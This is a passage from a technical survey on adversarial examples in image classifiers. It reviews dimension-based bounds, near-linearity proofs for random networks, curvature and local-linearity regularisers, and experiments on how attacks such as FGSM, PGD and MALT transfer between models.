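The spheres keep the same radius as n grows, while an image's L2 norm grows like √n. If we enlarge the spheres to match, the L2 limit for a 1% error rate becomes 2.33 for every n, so the change per pixel shrinks like 1/√n. The initial weights imply the same rate, so measuring how fast robustness falls cannot by itself distinguish the two explanations.

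The limit applies only to classifiers that make mistakes. With unlimited training data, a simpler network whose units square their inputs learned to separate the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a limit on MNIST. They constructed a set that contained 1% of the digits but lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a random digit. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest mistake was 1.3, so its error rate did not make this fragility unavoidable.

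Shafahi and colleagues drop the condition that the classifier makes mistakes and count any change of label within the budget. Their theorem covers images whose n values lie between 0 and 1, and any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of this cube. With a constant that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof, the share of the class that is both correctly classified and safe from L2 changes up to ε is at most

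U exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube, relative to a uniform spread. If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1 and the formula gives 0.7% for ε = 1, so more than 99% of the class would be within an L2 distance of 1 of a point with another label, for any n. By comparison, a 224 by 224 colour photograph has an L2 norm of nearly 200.

An evenly spread class would consist of pure static. Suppose instead that each input value of a class ranges evenly over only half the scale. Then U is 2ⁿ, and for n = 3,072 the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26, nearly half the whole cube's diagonal of 55. Real images are far more restricted, since neighbouring pixels are nearly equal. For this reason, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that the spread-out classes in these theorems don't resemble photographs, and that higher resolution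 should make classification easier. Shafahi and colleagues also warn that it is unreasonable to assume U stays the same as images grow.

For max-norm attacks such as FGSM, the theorem is weaker still. With ε = 8/255, the formula gives a share of about 5 even when U is 1. A share can never exceed 1, so this result places no limit on it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) judges that concentration of measure probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

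### The same photographs at four resolutions

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested both the assumption and the prediction on three image datasets: photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed), photographs of food in 30 classes (Food-30), and AI-generated pictures classified by which of ten generators made them (ResynthDB). They shrank large originals to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so the larger versions contained real extra detail.

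First they estimated how much of the cube each class fills by drawing a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and calculating the box's volume. For the seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average result corresponds to a box with sides about 0.45 times as long as the cube's. Over 3,072 dimensions, that gives about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube's volume. At 96 by 96 pixels, the sides are about 0.05 times as long as the cube's. Part of this drop may be an artefact, because the larger images have 27,648 dimensions and the researchers had only about 30,000 images per class, most of them altered copies of a few hundred originals. But the theorem fails by a wide margin regardless, because even with the volume measured at 32 by 32, it would guarantee adversarial examples only for root-mean-square changes of about half the pixel range.

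The proof that adversarial examples must exist doesn't apply when classes occupy tiny volumes, but a robust classifier may still be impossible. Such a classifier also requires the classes to be far enough apart, which is impractical to check for photographs.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore trained 192 networks, one for each combination of three datasets, four resolutions, four architectures and four defence settings (none, adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising). They attacked each network with repeated gradient steps and recorded the mean squared error per input value that was enough to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. On Food-30, this error fell at every increase in resolution for all 16 combinations of architecture and defence setting.

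The results are different when perturbations are measured in the L2 norm, which equals √(n × mean squared error). The table shows the results for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, after adversarial training.

| Images | Error at 64 pixels | Error at 400 pixels | L2 distance at 64 pixels | L2 distance at 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
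| ResynthDB | 5.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.80 | 0.32 |

Enlarging images from 64 to 400 pixels per side increases n 39-fold. Under the √n law, the L2 distance would stay constant and the mean squared error would fall 39-fold. On the seeds, the L2 distance rose from 1.7 to 4.6 and the mean squared error fell less than sixfold. The root-mean-square change per value fell from 4.0 brightness levels to 1.7, whereas the law predicts 0.6. Food-30 gives nearly the same result. On both datasets, the per-pixel budget shrank roughly as n^(−1/4), halfway between the law's n^(−1/2) and no dependence on n. The extra detail strengthened the class signal, but more slowly than the extra pixels helped the attacker.

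On ResynthDB, by contrast, the error fell 235-fold, far more than the law predicts. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that higher dimension does more harm when a classifier must rely on weak cues. Telling image generators apart probably depends on faint, fine-grained traces that a tiny change can erase or imitate, while seeds and plates of food can also be recognised by their shape and colour.

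Some networks trained without a defence followed the √n law closely. On Food-30, the L2 distance for an ordinary MobileNet, a small convolutional network, was 0.39 at 64 pixels and 0.46 at 400. This is not a direct test of the theorem about initial weights, because the convolutional networks had already been pretrained on ImageNet.

Attacks aimed at a particular class also needed less error at higher resolution. On the seeds, against the most robust network at each size, they needed 3.8 times the error of an untargeted attack at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. On ResynthDB, the ratio rose from 3.5 at 64 pixels to 3.9 at 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that the extra error needed for a targeted attack should vanish as n grows, but their proof assumes the same spread-out classes that their volume estimates contradict.

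The results for one of the four architectures are hard to explain by the number of network inputs alone. This architecture uses CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, and every image is first resized to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network's own n is the same at every resolution. Yet on Food-30, without any defence, the error needed to fool it fell from 3.99 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.12 × 10⁻⁷ as the images grew. The cause could be the finer detail in the larger images, or that an attacker who changes the image before resizing has more pixels to change.

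## How linear a deep network is around an input

FGSM computes the gradient at the original image, and the formulas for its damage assume that the gradient stays the same after every pixel has changed by ε. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this to be roughly true, because engineers build networks from nearly linear parts and tune even sigmoid networks to avoid saturation. Their main evidence was that FGSM works. Other researchers have since tested the assumption more directly. Proofs about networks with random weights support it, but measurements on trained networks are less favourable. The measurements also show that networks trained to resist attack are usually more linear than ordinary ones.

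### What "linear" can mean

Three different claims are easy to confuse:

- Exact linearity: the image and the adversarial example lie in the same linear region, so every logit is a linear function on the line between them.
- Near-linearity: the line crosses borders between regions, but the gradient changes little along it.
- One-step success: a single step based on the gradient at the image is enough to change the label.

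The change in any score f over a step η depends only on the average slope along the way:

f(x + η) − f(x) = average of η·∇f(x + tη), for t from 0 to 1

The slope is constant along the path if the network is exactly linear, and stays close to its starting value if the network is nearly linear. Whether the attack succeeds depends only on the average slope. Suppose f, the correct class's lead over its closest rival, starts at 1, and the step has a length of 2. The lead falls to 0.5 over the first half unit (a slope of −1), rises back to 1 over the next half unit (a slope of +1), and falls to −2 over the last unit (a slope of −3). The attack succeeds even though the slope changed sign, so one-step success implies neither exact linearity nor near-linearity.

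A failed FGSM step is just as hard to interpret. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) used FGSM to estimate how far points lie from a network's decision boundary. When networks were trained well past the point of lowest test loss, the loss gradient became vanishingly small at many points far from the boundary, and was often computed as exactly zero. FGSM fails at these points, but the loss can be flat because the network is almost certain of its answer, even where its logits are steep and perfectly linear.

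### One gradient step on a random network

For networks with random weights, near-linearity is a theorem. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with k hidden units and a single output:

f(x) = (1/√k) Σₗ aₗ ψ(wₗ·x)

The sign of f(x) is the predicted class. Each aₗ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ψ is the activation function. The entries of each weight vector wₗ are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/n, so wₗ has length about 1. The input has L2 norm √n, so its root-mean-square value is 1. Each wₗ·x then follows a standard normal distribution.

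The proof for smooth activation functions compares the sizes of three quantities.

The output f(x) is a sum of k terms of order 1 with random signs, divided by √k. The random signs make the sum grow like √k, so f(x) is of order 1 for any n and k.

The gradient is (1/√k) Σₗ aₗ ψ′(wₗ·x) wₗ, a sum of k vectors with random signs and lengths of order 1, divided by √k, so its length is also of order 1.

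The curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves. Along a fixed unit vector u, it is (1/√k) Σₗ aₗ ψ″(wₗ·x)(wₗ·u)². Each factor (wₗ·u)² is about 1/n, so the curvature in that direction is also about 1/n. But the attacker can move in any direction, and the curvature is larger in the worst direction than in a typical one, so the bound over all directions rises to about 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

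A step of length R can therefore change the gradient by at most about R/√n. This is negligible compared with the gradient until R approaches √n, the norm of the input. But the attacker only needs a step of length |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖₂ to bring the output to zero, and this is of order 1, or ‖x‖₂/√n. For an input with 3,072 values, the norm is about 55 and the required step is about 1, less than 2% of the norm.

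Bubeck and colleagues make this precise with a short lemma. For a step along the gradient, the error in the linear approximation is at most the predicted change in output times the largest relative change in the gradient within the step's length. If the attacker chooses a step predicted to turn f(x) into −f(x), a change of 2|f(x)|, the sign flips as long as the gradient changes by less than half its length.

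Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the first-order damage is large in a randomly initialized network. Bubeck and colleagues' theorem adds that the first-order formula is accurate over the distance the attacker needs.

### Thousands of borders, almost the same gradient

The ReLU needs a different proof because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so it has no second derivative at that point. Bubeck and colleagues bound the change in the gradient directly. Their theorem for ReLU networks requires more than about n log² n hidden units but fewer than about exp(n^0.24).

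A rough calculation shows how a ReLU network can be nearly linear without being exactly linear. When the input moves by a distance of 1, a random unit switches on or off with probability about 1/(π√n), or 0.57% for n = 3,072. In a network with a million hidden units, about 5,700 units switch, and each switch takes the path across a border between linear regions. But the weight vectors of these units have random signs and mostly cancel, so together they change the gradient by a vector of length √0.0057, or about 0.08. The gradient itself has a length of about 0.7, so it changes by only about 11%, and one step is enough to flip the sign of the output.

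Every such network also contains an exactly linear function. A ReLU's output is half its input plus half its input's absolute value. Adding up the half-input terms gives a linear function whose gradient points along Σₗ aₗwₗ for every input. Bubeck and colleagues note that a step in this fixed direction could replace the gradient step in their proof, so the same direction would work for different inputs.

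The theorem concerns a step along the gradient, measured in the L2 norm, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient's signs. For a two-layer random network the difference should be small, because the gradient's entries are approximately Gaussian and a sign step of equal L2 length keeps about 80% of the first-order effect. The bound on how much the gradient changes also holds for steps in every direction. A sign step about a quarter longer should therefore have the same effect, with an ε of roughly 1/√n.

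### Deeper, wider and convolutional networks

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers. A gradient step about 1/√n times as long as the input again flips the sign of the output, because the gradient hardly changes within a large ball around the input. How closely the network follows its linear approximation depends on its bottlenecks, the layers narrower than all those before them.

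The theorem describes a limit of very large networks, far from those used in practice. Its proof requires the narrowest layer to have at least (Cℓ log d)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d is the size of the widest layer and C is an unspecified constant. Even with one hidden layer, C = 1 and log d = 8, that is more than 10²⁰⁰ units. The allowed step also grows exponentially with the number of layers.

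Bartlett and colleagues prove that when the number of layers grows as a suitable power of n, a random ReLU network may compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples because its output barely changes with its input.

In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) remove the upper limit on width and allow almost any activation function with a reasonably well-behaved slope. The analysis is hard because the step direction depends on the same random weights as the network's response to it. They separate the weights into the part that determines the hidden units' activations at x and the remaining part. Because the weights are Gaussian, the remaining part is independent of those activations, which lets them calculate how f(x) and the output after the step vary together.

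This argument establishes near-linearity only along the gradient, not throughout a ball around the input, so it doesn't carry over to the sign step as easily as the proof by Bubeck and colleagues does. Montanari and Wu also give a case where the scale of the input matters. If a unit's output is zero until its input exceeds 1, and the image has a norm far below √n, every unit stays at zero and a small perturbation doesn't change the network's output.

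All of these proofs are for fully connected networks, while image classifiers are mostly convolutional. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a single gradient step of constant length flips the sign of a random convolutional network's output with probability at least 95%. If most input values are not close to zero, this step is again about 1/√n times as long as the input.

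Their proof follows the same plan. With high probability, the output is at most a, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. If an attacker follows the gradient downhill for that distance, the slope stays at least 2C/3, so the output falls by at least 4a/3 and passes zero. A slightly longer argument replaces this continuous path with a single step.

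The hard part is showing that the convolutions don't stretch any small change too much. A convolution uses the same few weights at every position, so its full matrix contains far less randomness than a fully connected layer's. Daniely and Mehalel use a Fourier transform to split the matrix into small blocks, one for each spatial frequency, then apply standard results on random matrices to each block.

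The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, a limit on how fast the number of channels grows from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU. The number of channels in every layer, including the input, must also be at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions. A colour image has three channels at any resolution, so a large enough image violates this condition.

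### Does training preserve near-linearity?

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether a network stays nearly linear after training. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) partly answers this for networks with one hidden layer and training data in a flat subspace, the setting in which Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi had proved that adversarial examples exist. Training doesn't change the weights in directions orthogonal to that subspace. If the image moves a distance R in those directions, the corresponding part of the gradient changes by at most about R divided by the square root of the number of orthogonal directions, up to logarithmic factors. The network therefore stays nearly linear in those directions, as it was at initialization.

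The theorem assumes that only the first layer is trained and that the activation function is smooth and always has a positive slope. It does not cover directions in which the training images differ, where training does change the weights.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST image of a 4 along the FGSM direction, over a range of positive and negative ε, and plotted the ten logits of a trained maxout network. They describe the curves as "conspicuously piecewise linear". The network classified the image correctly only in a narrow range around ε = 0, and its wrong answers stayed the same over wide ranges of ε. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets, because a wrong answer from a tiny pocket would last only over a short range of ε.

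The plot is weaker evidence for linearity. A maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so its logits had to be piecewise linear in ε. The plot shows long, fairly straight stretches in the curves, but only for one image of a digit.

### Counting the pieces

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) showed how to find every point where a straight path crosses from one linear region into another. Within a region, the input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate along the path, so a simple equation gives the point where it passes through zero. Their algorithm splits the path at these points for the first layer, then treats each piece as a new straight path for the next layer.

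They illustrate the method with a toy network of two ReLUs that takes a loan applicant's age and income. Along the path, age rises from 20 to 30 and income rises from $30,000 to $50,000. The input to the first ReLU goes from −1 to 2 and crosses zero a third of the way along. The input to the second goes from 4 to −2 and crosses zero two thirds of the way along. The network is therefore linear on each of three equal pieces of the path.

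For networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they counted the pieces between an image and its FGSM version, and between the same image and a randomly perturbed one, then divided each count by the length of the path. They also compared ordinary networks with robust networks trained either on PGD examples or with DiffAI, which uses guaranteed bounds on the network's output over a whole neighbourhood. The table gives median ratios.

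| Comparison of pieces per unit of distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM ÷ random direction, ordinary training | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| FGSM ÷ random direction, PGD training | 1.22 | 1.84 |
| FGSM ÷ random direction, DiffAI training | 0.98 | 1.67 |
| Ordinary ÷ PGD training, FGSM direction | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Ordinary ÷ DiffAI training, FGSM direction | 3.05 | 3.37 |

Adversarial examples thus lie many linear regions away from the original image. An FGSM path usually crosses more region borders than a random path, but for ordinary networks on MNIST, the ratio of FGSM to random crossings was 0.99 or less for a quarter of the images.

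Sotoudeh and Thakur falsified exact linearity, which they consider the fundamental assumption behind the linear explanation. But Goodfellow and colleagues didn't need exact linearity, and the plot in their paper has visible corners. The random ReLU network above shows that a path can cross thousands of borders while the gradient hardly changes. We should also expect FGSM paths to cross more borders than random paths of the same length, because changes that add up in the output probably add up in many hidden units too, so more of these units switch. In a random change, the contributions mostly cancel.

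Sotoudeh and Thakur recognise that near-linearity would be enough, and also tested it. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece along the FGSM path, weighting the pieces by length, and found an average difference of more than 250%. This looks decisive, since even a gradient that reversed direction but kept its length would differ from the original by only 200%.

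However, FGSM uses the gradient of the loss, which changes greatly even when the logits are exactly linear. In the earlier logistic regression example, an attack moves the margin from 2 to −2. The length of the gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, which rises from 12% to 88% and averages 50% along the path. The average relative change in the loss gradient is therefore about 320%, although its direction never changes and FGSM is exactly optimal. The 250% figure is compatible with perfectly linear logits if it refers to the loss gradient, but it is strong evidence against near-linearity if it refers to the logits. Measuring only the change in direction would distinguish the two cases.

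### One step against twenty

The gap between one-step and many-step attacks roughly measures nonlinearity and avoids this problem, because the sign step ignores the gradient's length. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) made this comparison in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, using ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They attacked the network after ordinary training and again after 20 more epochs on adversarial examples. The table gives accuracy at ε = 4/255.

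| Attack | Ordinary training | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

A single FGSM step fools the ordinary network on most images but fails on more than a third. PGD found a damaging perturbation for nearly all of those as well, so the single step failed because the gradient at the original image pointed it in the wrong direction. An ordinary network is thus linear enough to make FGSM a serious attack, but FGSM is not close to the best attack, even when pixels change by only four brightness levels.

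For the fine-tuned network, a 20-step attack reduces accuracy by only four points more than a one-step attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical, because the robust network is harder to fool, yet the simplest attack on it works almost as well as a complex one.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues confirmed this by measuring curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input values, and its 3,072 eigenvalues give the curvature in 3,072 perpendicular directions. The second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are zero at a single point, so they miss the bends at the borders between regions. The researchers therefore compared gradients at points a small but finite distance apart. Averaged over 100 test images, the curvature fell sharply after fine-tuning, both on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of photographed house numbers.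 Before fine-tuning, only a few directions had strong curvature. Cross-sections of the decision boundaries also became flatter, so the change was not confined to the loss.

The piece counts mostly agree. Networks trained with DiffAI had about a third as many pieces as ordinary ones, and PGD training reduced the count on CIFAR-10 but slightly increased it on MNIST. The count doesn't measure how much the slope changes at each border, so the MNIST result doesn't show that the PGD networks' gradients varied more.

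### How curvature shortens the distance

Curvature could be low in robust networks as a side effect of something else. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think that it matters in itself. Suppose the classifier makes a mistake once the loss has risen by c, and approximate the loss around the image by a quadratic function. If the gradient g points in the direction of greatest curvature ν, the L2 distance r to the nearest mistake satisfies

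‖g‖₂ r + ½νr² = c

With ‖g‖₂ = 1 and c = 1, the distance is 1 if there is no curvature. It falls to 0.5 for ν = 4, 0.33 for ν = 12 and 0.2 for ν = 40. The loss has the same initial slope in each case, but the slope increases faster when ν is larger, so the first-order formula underestimates the increase in loss by more.

When the gradient points elsewhere, the equation gives a lower bound on the distance, and a similar formula gives an upper bound. In practice, the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature were fairly well aligned. Their normalised inner product averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random vectors at this n and 1 for parallel vectors.

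They then trained networks to have low curvature without using adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, penalizes the change in the loss gradient between an image and a nearby point in a direction where they expect high curvature. On CIFAR-10, against 20 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255, a ResNet-18 had 0.0% accuracy after ordinary training, 36.3% with CURE and 43.7% with adversarial training. For a larger network, the figures were 0.0%, 41.4% and 45.8%. Reducing curvature therefore brings most of the benefit of adversarial training.

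### Measuring and training local linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure local linearity over the whole region that an attacker may reach. Their measure γ is the largest error that the linear approximation of the loss makes anywhere in that region:

γ = the maximum of |loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ·g|, over all δ with max norm at most ε

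They estimated γ with 50 optimisation steps per image, so the true value may be higher. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, γ was around 0.1 in networks trained against PGD with four or more steps. With one or two steps it was around 10, a very large error given that guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. Regularisers such as the one in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) aim to prevent this breakdown.

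The definition of γ immediately limits the damage that an attacker can do:

|loss(x + δ) − loss(x)| ≤ |δ·g| + γ

Qin and colleagues therefore penalise both terms on the right during training. They use softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. The table compares their regulariser with adversarial training of the same network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The strongest attack targets each wrong class in turn.

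| Training | No attack | 20 sign steps | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| Local linearity regulariser | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training gives better accuracy than the regulariser against the weaker attack, but it loses eight points when the attack gets stronger, compared with three for the regulariser, because a stronger attack gains less against a more linear network. On ImageNet, the regulariser reached 47% accuracy at ε = 4/255, measured on 1,000 images. Training with it was five times faster than adversarial training because the search for δ needed fewer steps.

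### Why a linear loss makes a network robust

These results seem to contradict the linear explanation, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that linearity is beneficial for robustness, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed. But the two claims are partly about different functions. The linear explanation concerns the logits, while curvature and γ are measured on the loss.

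The cross-entropy loss can never be negative, and this forces a nearly linear loss to be nearly flat around an image that the network classifies well. If an attacker may add δ, they may also subtract it, leaving aside the limits of the pixel range. By the definition of γ,

0 ≤ loss(x − δ) ≤ loss(x) − δ·g + γ

so δ·g is at most loss(x) + γ. Putting this into the approximation for loss(x + δ) gives

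loss(x + δ) ≤ 2 loss(x) + 2γ

If the loss at the image is 0.1 and γ is also 0.1, no perturbation within the budget can raise the loss above 0.4, so the network gives the correct class a probability of at least 67%. The slope cannot be steep, because the loss would then fall below zero on the other side of the image. Qin and colleagues likewise conclude, using some approximations, that reducing γ and the ordinary loss is enough to reduce the loss under attack, although they got better results on ImageNet when they also penalised the slope.

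Linear logits offer no such protection, since they can be negative and their slopes can be as steep as training makes them. A perfectly linear classifier can have a very nonlinear loss, as measured by γ. In the logistic regression example, the attack raises the loss by 2, while the first-order formula predicts an increase of 0.48, so γ is at least 1.5.

The logits of robust networks also seem more linear, judging by the flatter decision boundaries and most of the piece counts. This is compatible with the arithmetic behind the linear explanation, in which a linear score is fragile only if its slope is large compared with the lead the attacker has to overcome. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that networks are fragile because they are not nonlinear enough, since extra curvature near the image helps the attacker.

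Goodfellow and colleagues had described a different kind of nonlinearity as the goal. They noted that a network with a hidden layer can be constant near each training image and still produce different outputs for different images, which a linear model cannot do. Such a network would be constant, and therefore linear, within the range of the attacker's perturbations, and nonlinear only in the space between the classes.

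### A transformer and a linear rule for choosing targets

Most of these measurements are on convolutional networks for small images. Melamed and colleagues also tested a version of Swin-L trained to resist attack on ImageNet. Swin-L is a transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. They also tested a robust convolutional network for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. For each image, they followed two paths to the edge of the budget, one along the gradient and one in a random direction, and computed the gradient at 100 evenly spaced points on each. The budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-100.

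They conclude that both networks are almost linear over these distances and that a linear approximation predicts their outputs well. This extends the earlier findings to a large transformer, but both networks were robust, so we can't infer from it how linear an ordinary transformer is.

Their attack, MALT, provides more practical evidence. In a linear classifier, the L2 distance from an input to the boundary with another class is the gap between the two logits divided by the L2 norm of the difference between their gradients. A class with a low logit can therefore be closer than the runner-up if the difference between the gradients is large enough. MALT computes this ratio at the original image for the 100 classes with the highest logits, then runs a multi-step attack towards the nine with the smallest ratios.

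AutoAttack, the standard combination of attacks for testing robust models, instead aims its targeted attacks at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. In tests on several robust models, MALT fooled the network on every image where AutoAttack succeeded and on some where AutoAttack failed. In two of those cases, the successful target classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. MALT needs 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack.

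A rule that is exact for linear classifiers can thus identify good targets in a deep network from gradients at a single point. The network does not have to be nearly linear for this to work, because the gradients can change along the way as long as the ranking of the classes stays roughly the same. Melamed and colleagues still use 100 gradient steps to reach each target.

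## Why perturbations transfer, and explanations that compete with linearity

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one network also fools others. A good theory must explain why separately trained networks have the same weakness, and Goodfellow and colleagues thought that linearity explained it.

### The linear account

For a linear score, a perturbation raises the loss whenever its dot product with the gradient is positive, and changes the label if it is also long enough. A perturbation at 60 degrees to the gradient has half the effect of an equally long one along the gradient, so it must be twice as long to have the same effect. A perturbation made for one network therefore works on a second if their gradients point in roughly the same direction and the perturbation is somewhat longer than the shortest one that would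 change the second network's label.

Goodfellow and colleagues also suggested that the gradients agree because current networks all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same training set. Such a classifier learns roughly the same weights from any large sample of the data, since learning algorithms generalise. Networks that resemble it should therefore make the same mistakes, and even choose the same wrong class.

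To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network on MNIST and gave them to two shallow models: softmax regression, which is a linear classifier, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern.

| Shallow model | Chose the maxout network's wrong class | Chose it when both models erred |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 54.6% | 84.6% |
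| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

Dividing the first column by the second shows that about 65% of the images that fooled the maxout network also fooled softmax regression, compared with 29% for the RBF network. The second column controls for this difference, and softmax regression still agrees with the maxout network far more often than the RBF network does.

The RBF network's 54.3% agreement rate is harder to interpret. A random choice among the nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time. The RBF network also agreed with softmax regression on 53.6% of their shared errors, and Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that its behaviour has a strong linear component. But some digits look alike, and any reasonable classifier would sooner mistake a damaged 4 for a 9 than for a 0. Softmax regression's 30-point lead over the RBF network is therefore better evidence for the linear account. Goodfellow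 and colleagues claim only that linear behaviour explains a significant share of the shared mistakes.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests whether adversarial examples come from quirks of individual networks that averaging would cancel out. The experiment combined twelve maxout networks trained from different random seeds. With ε = 0.25, an attack on the whole ensemble caused a 91.1% error rate, and an attack on just one member still caused the ensemble to misclassify 87.9% of the images. Randomness in training is therefore not the cause. But the twelve networks had the same architecture and training data, so the experiment can't rule out a weakness specific to either.

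### How many directions two networks share

If every direction close enough to the gradient works, an attacker should have many to choose from. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), with Goodfellow among them, worked out how many can be perpendicular to one another. Suppose that the shortest successful step uses a fraction α of the L2 budget. A full-length step r, written as a unit vector, then succeeds if g·r ≥ α‖g‖₂. The squared components of g along k perpendicular directions add up to at most ‖g‖₂², so kα² ≤ 1 and

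k ≤ 1/α²

This limit can be reached, up to rounding, as long as it doesn't exceed n. An attacker with five times the necessary budget has 25 perpendicular directions that work.

Tramèr and colleagues then searched for such directions on MNIST with an L2 budget of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel. They counted how many of these directions also fooled a second network, and tested random perturbations from the space the directions span.

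| Networks | Directions that fool the first | Of these, fool the second | Random mixture fools the first | Random mixture fools the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

Adversarial examples thus fill large connected regions, as the linear account predicts. But the convolutional networks shared only about 15% of the directions, compared with 56% for the fully connected networks.

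Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image can move before each of two models' predictions changes. Along the adversarial direction, the first network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the two networks' boundaries were 0.32 apart. The gap was still only 0.63 when the second network was adversarially trained. An attack with an L2 norm of 5 overshoots the first boundary by much more than either gap. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together in random directions and towards the nearest image of another class, so the agreement is not specific to adversarial directions.

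An attacker may not even need a substitute model. Tramèr and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier to tell 3s from 7s. They then shifted every test digit by an L2 distance of 4 in the direction from the average of its own class to the average of the other.

| Classifier | Accuracy on normal digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
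| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The same shift harms all four, but harms the most accurate one least.

### When attacks fail to transfer

Two models can both be vulnerable to small perturbations without being vulnerable to the same ones. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by adding a mark to the two centre pixels of images of 3s and 7s. The two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. A linear model can't use this mark, because neither pixel alone carries any information about the class. A quadratic model can use it by multiplying the two values, since the product is negative for a 3 and positive for a 7.

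Before the change, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the linear and the quadratic model. Afterwards, both models were still fragile, but perturbations made for the linear model did not fool the quadratic one. Flipping the sign of one centre pixel fooled only the quadratic model. Transfer therefore depends on models learning similar things, which training on the same task does not guarantee.

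Recent work suggests that ordinary networks often share less than the MNIST experiments imply. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared the parts of the input to which different networks are sensitive under attack. The similarity was near zero between two ordinary classifiers, and between an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one. Among adversarially trained classifiers it was consistently positive, even across architectures, and PGD examples transferred in the same pattern. These results fit the linear account, since adversarially trained networks are usually more linear, but they would be equally consistent with those networks having learned the same visible features.

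*Defense That Attacks* (2025) favours shared features as the explanation for transfer, because adversarially trained networks rely more on recognisable parts of objects. It also reports that attacks made on these networks transfer to many kinds of target, whereas *Shared Vulnerabilities* found weak transfer from robust networks to ordinary ones. Ordinary networks can also share weaknesses if they are closely related, such as two sizes of the same architecture. For detectors of faked media, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that a shared architecture mattered more for one attack, and shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. The study did not measure gradients, so it doesn't show whether aligned gradients were the reason.

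In a review of earlier research, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) attributes failed transfer to mismatches in the models' internal geometry. Researchers have located the mismatch in the gradients near the image, in the brittle features that each model extracts, or in weak correlations between whole sets of features. The linear account covers mismatched gradients, but not which features the gradients respond to.

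### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin rejected the argument from dimension and attributed adversarial examples to the tilt of the decision boundary instead. Training and test images occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate the classes within that part and still tilt so far that it runs close to every one of those images.

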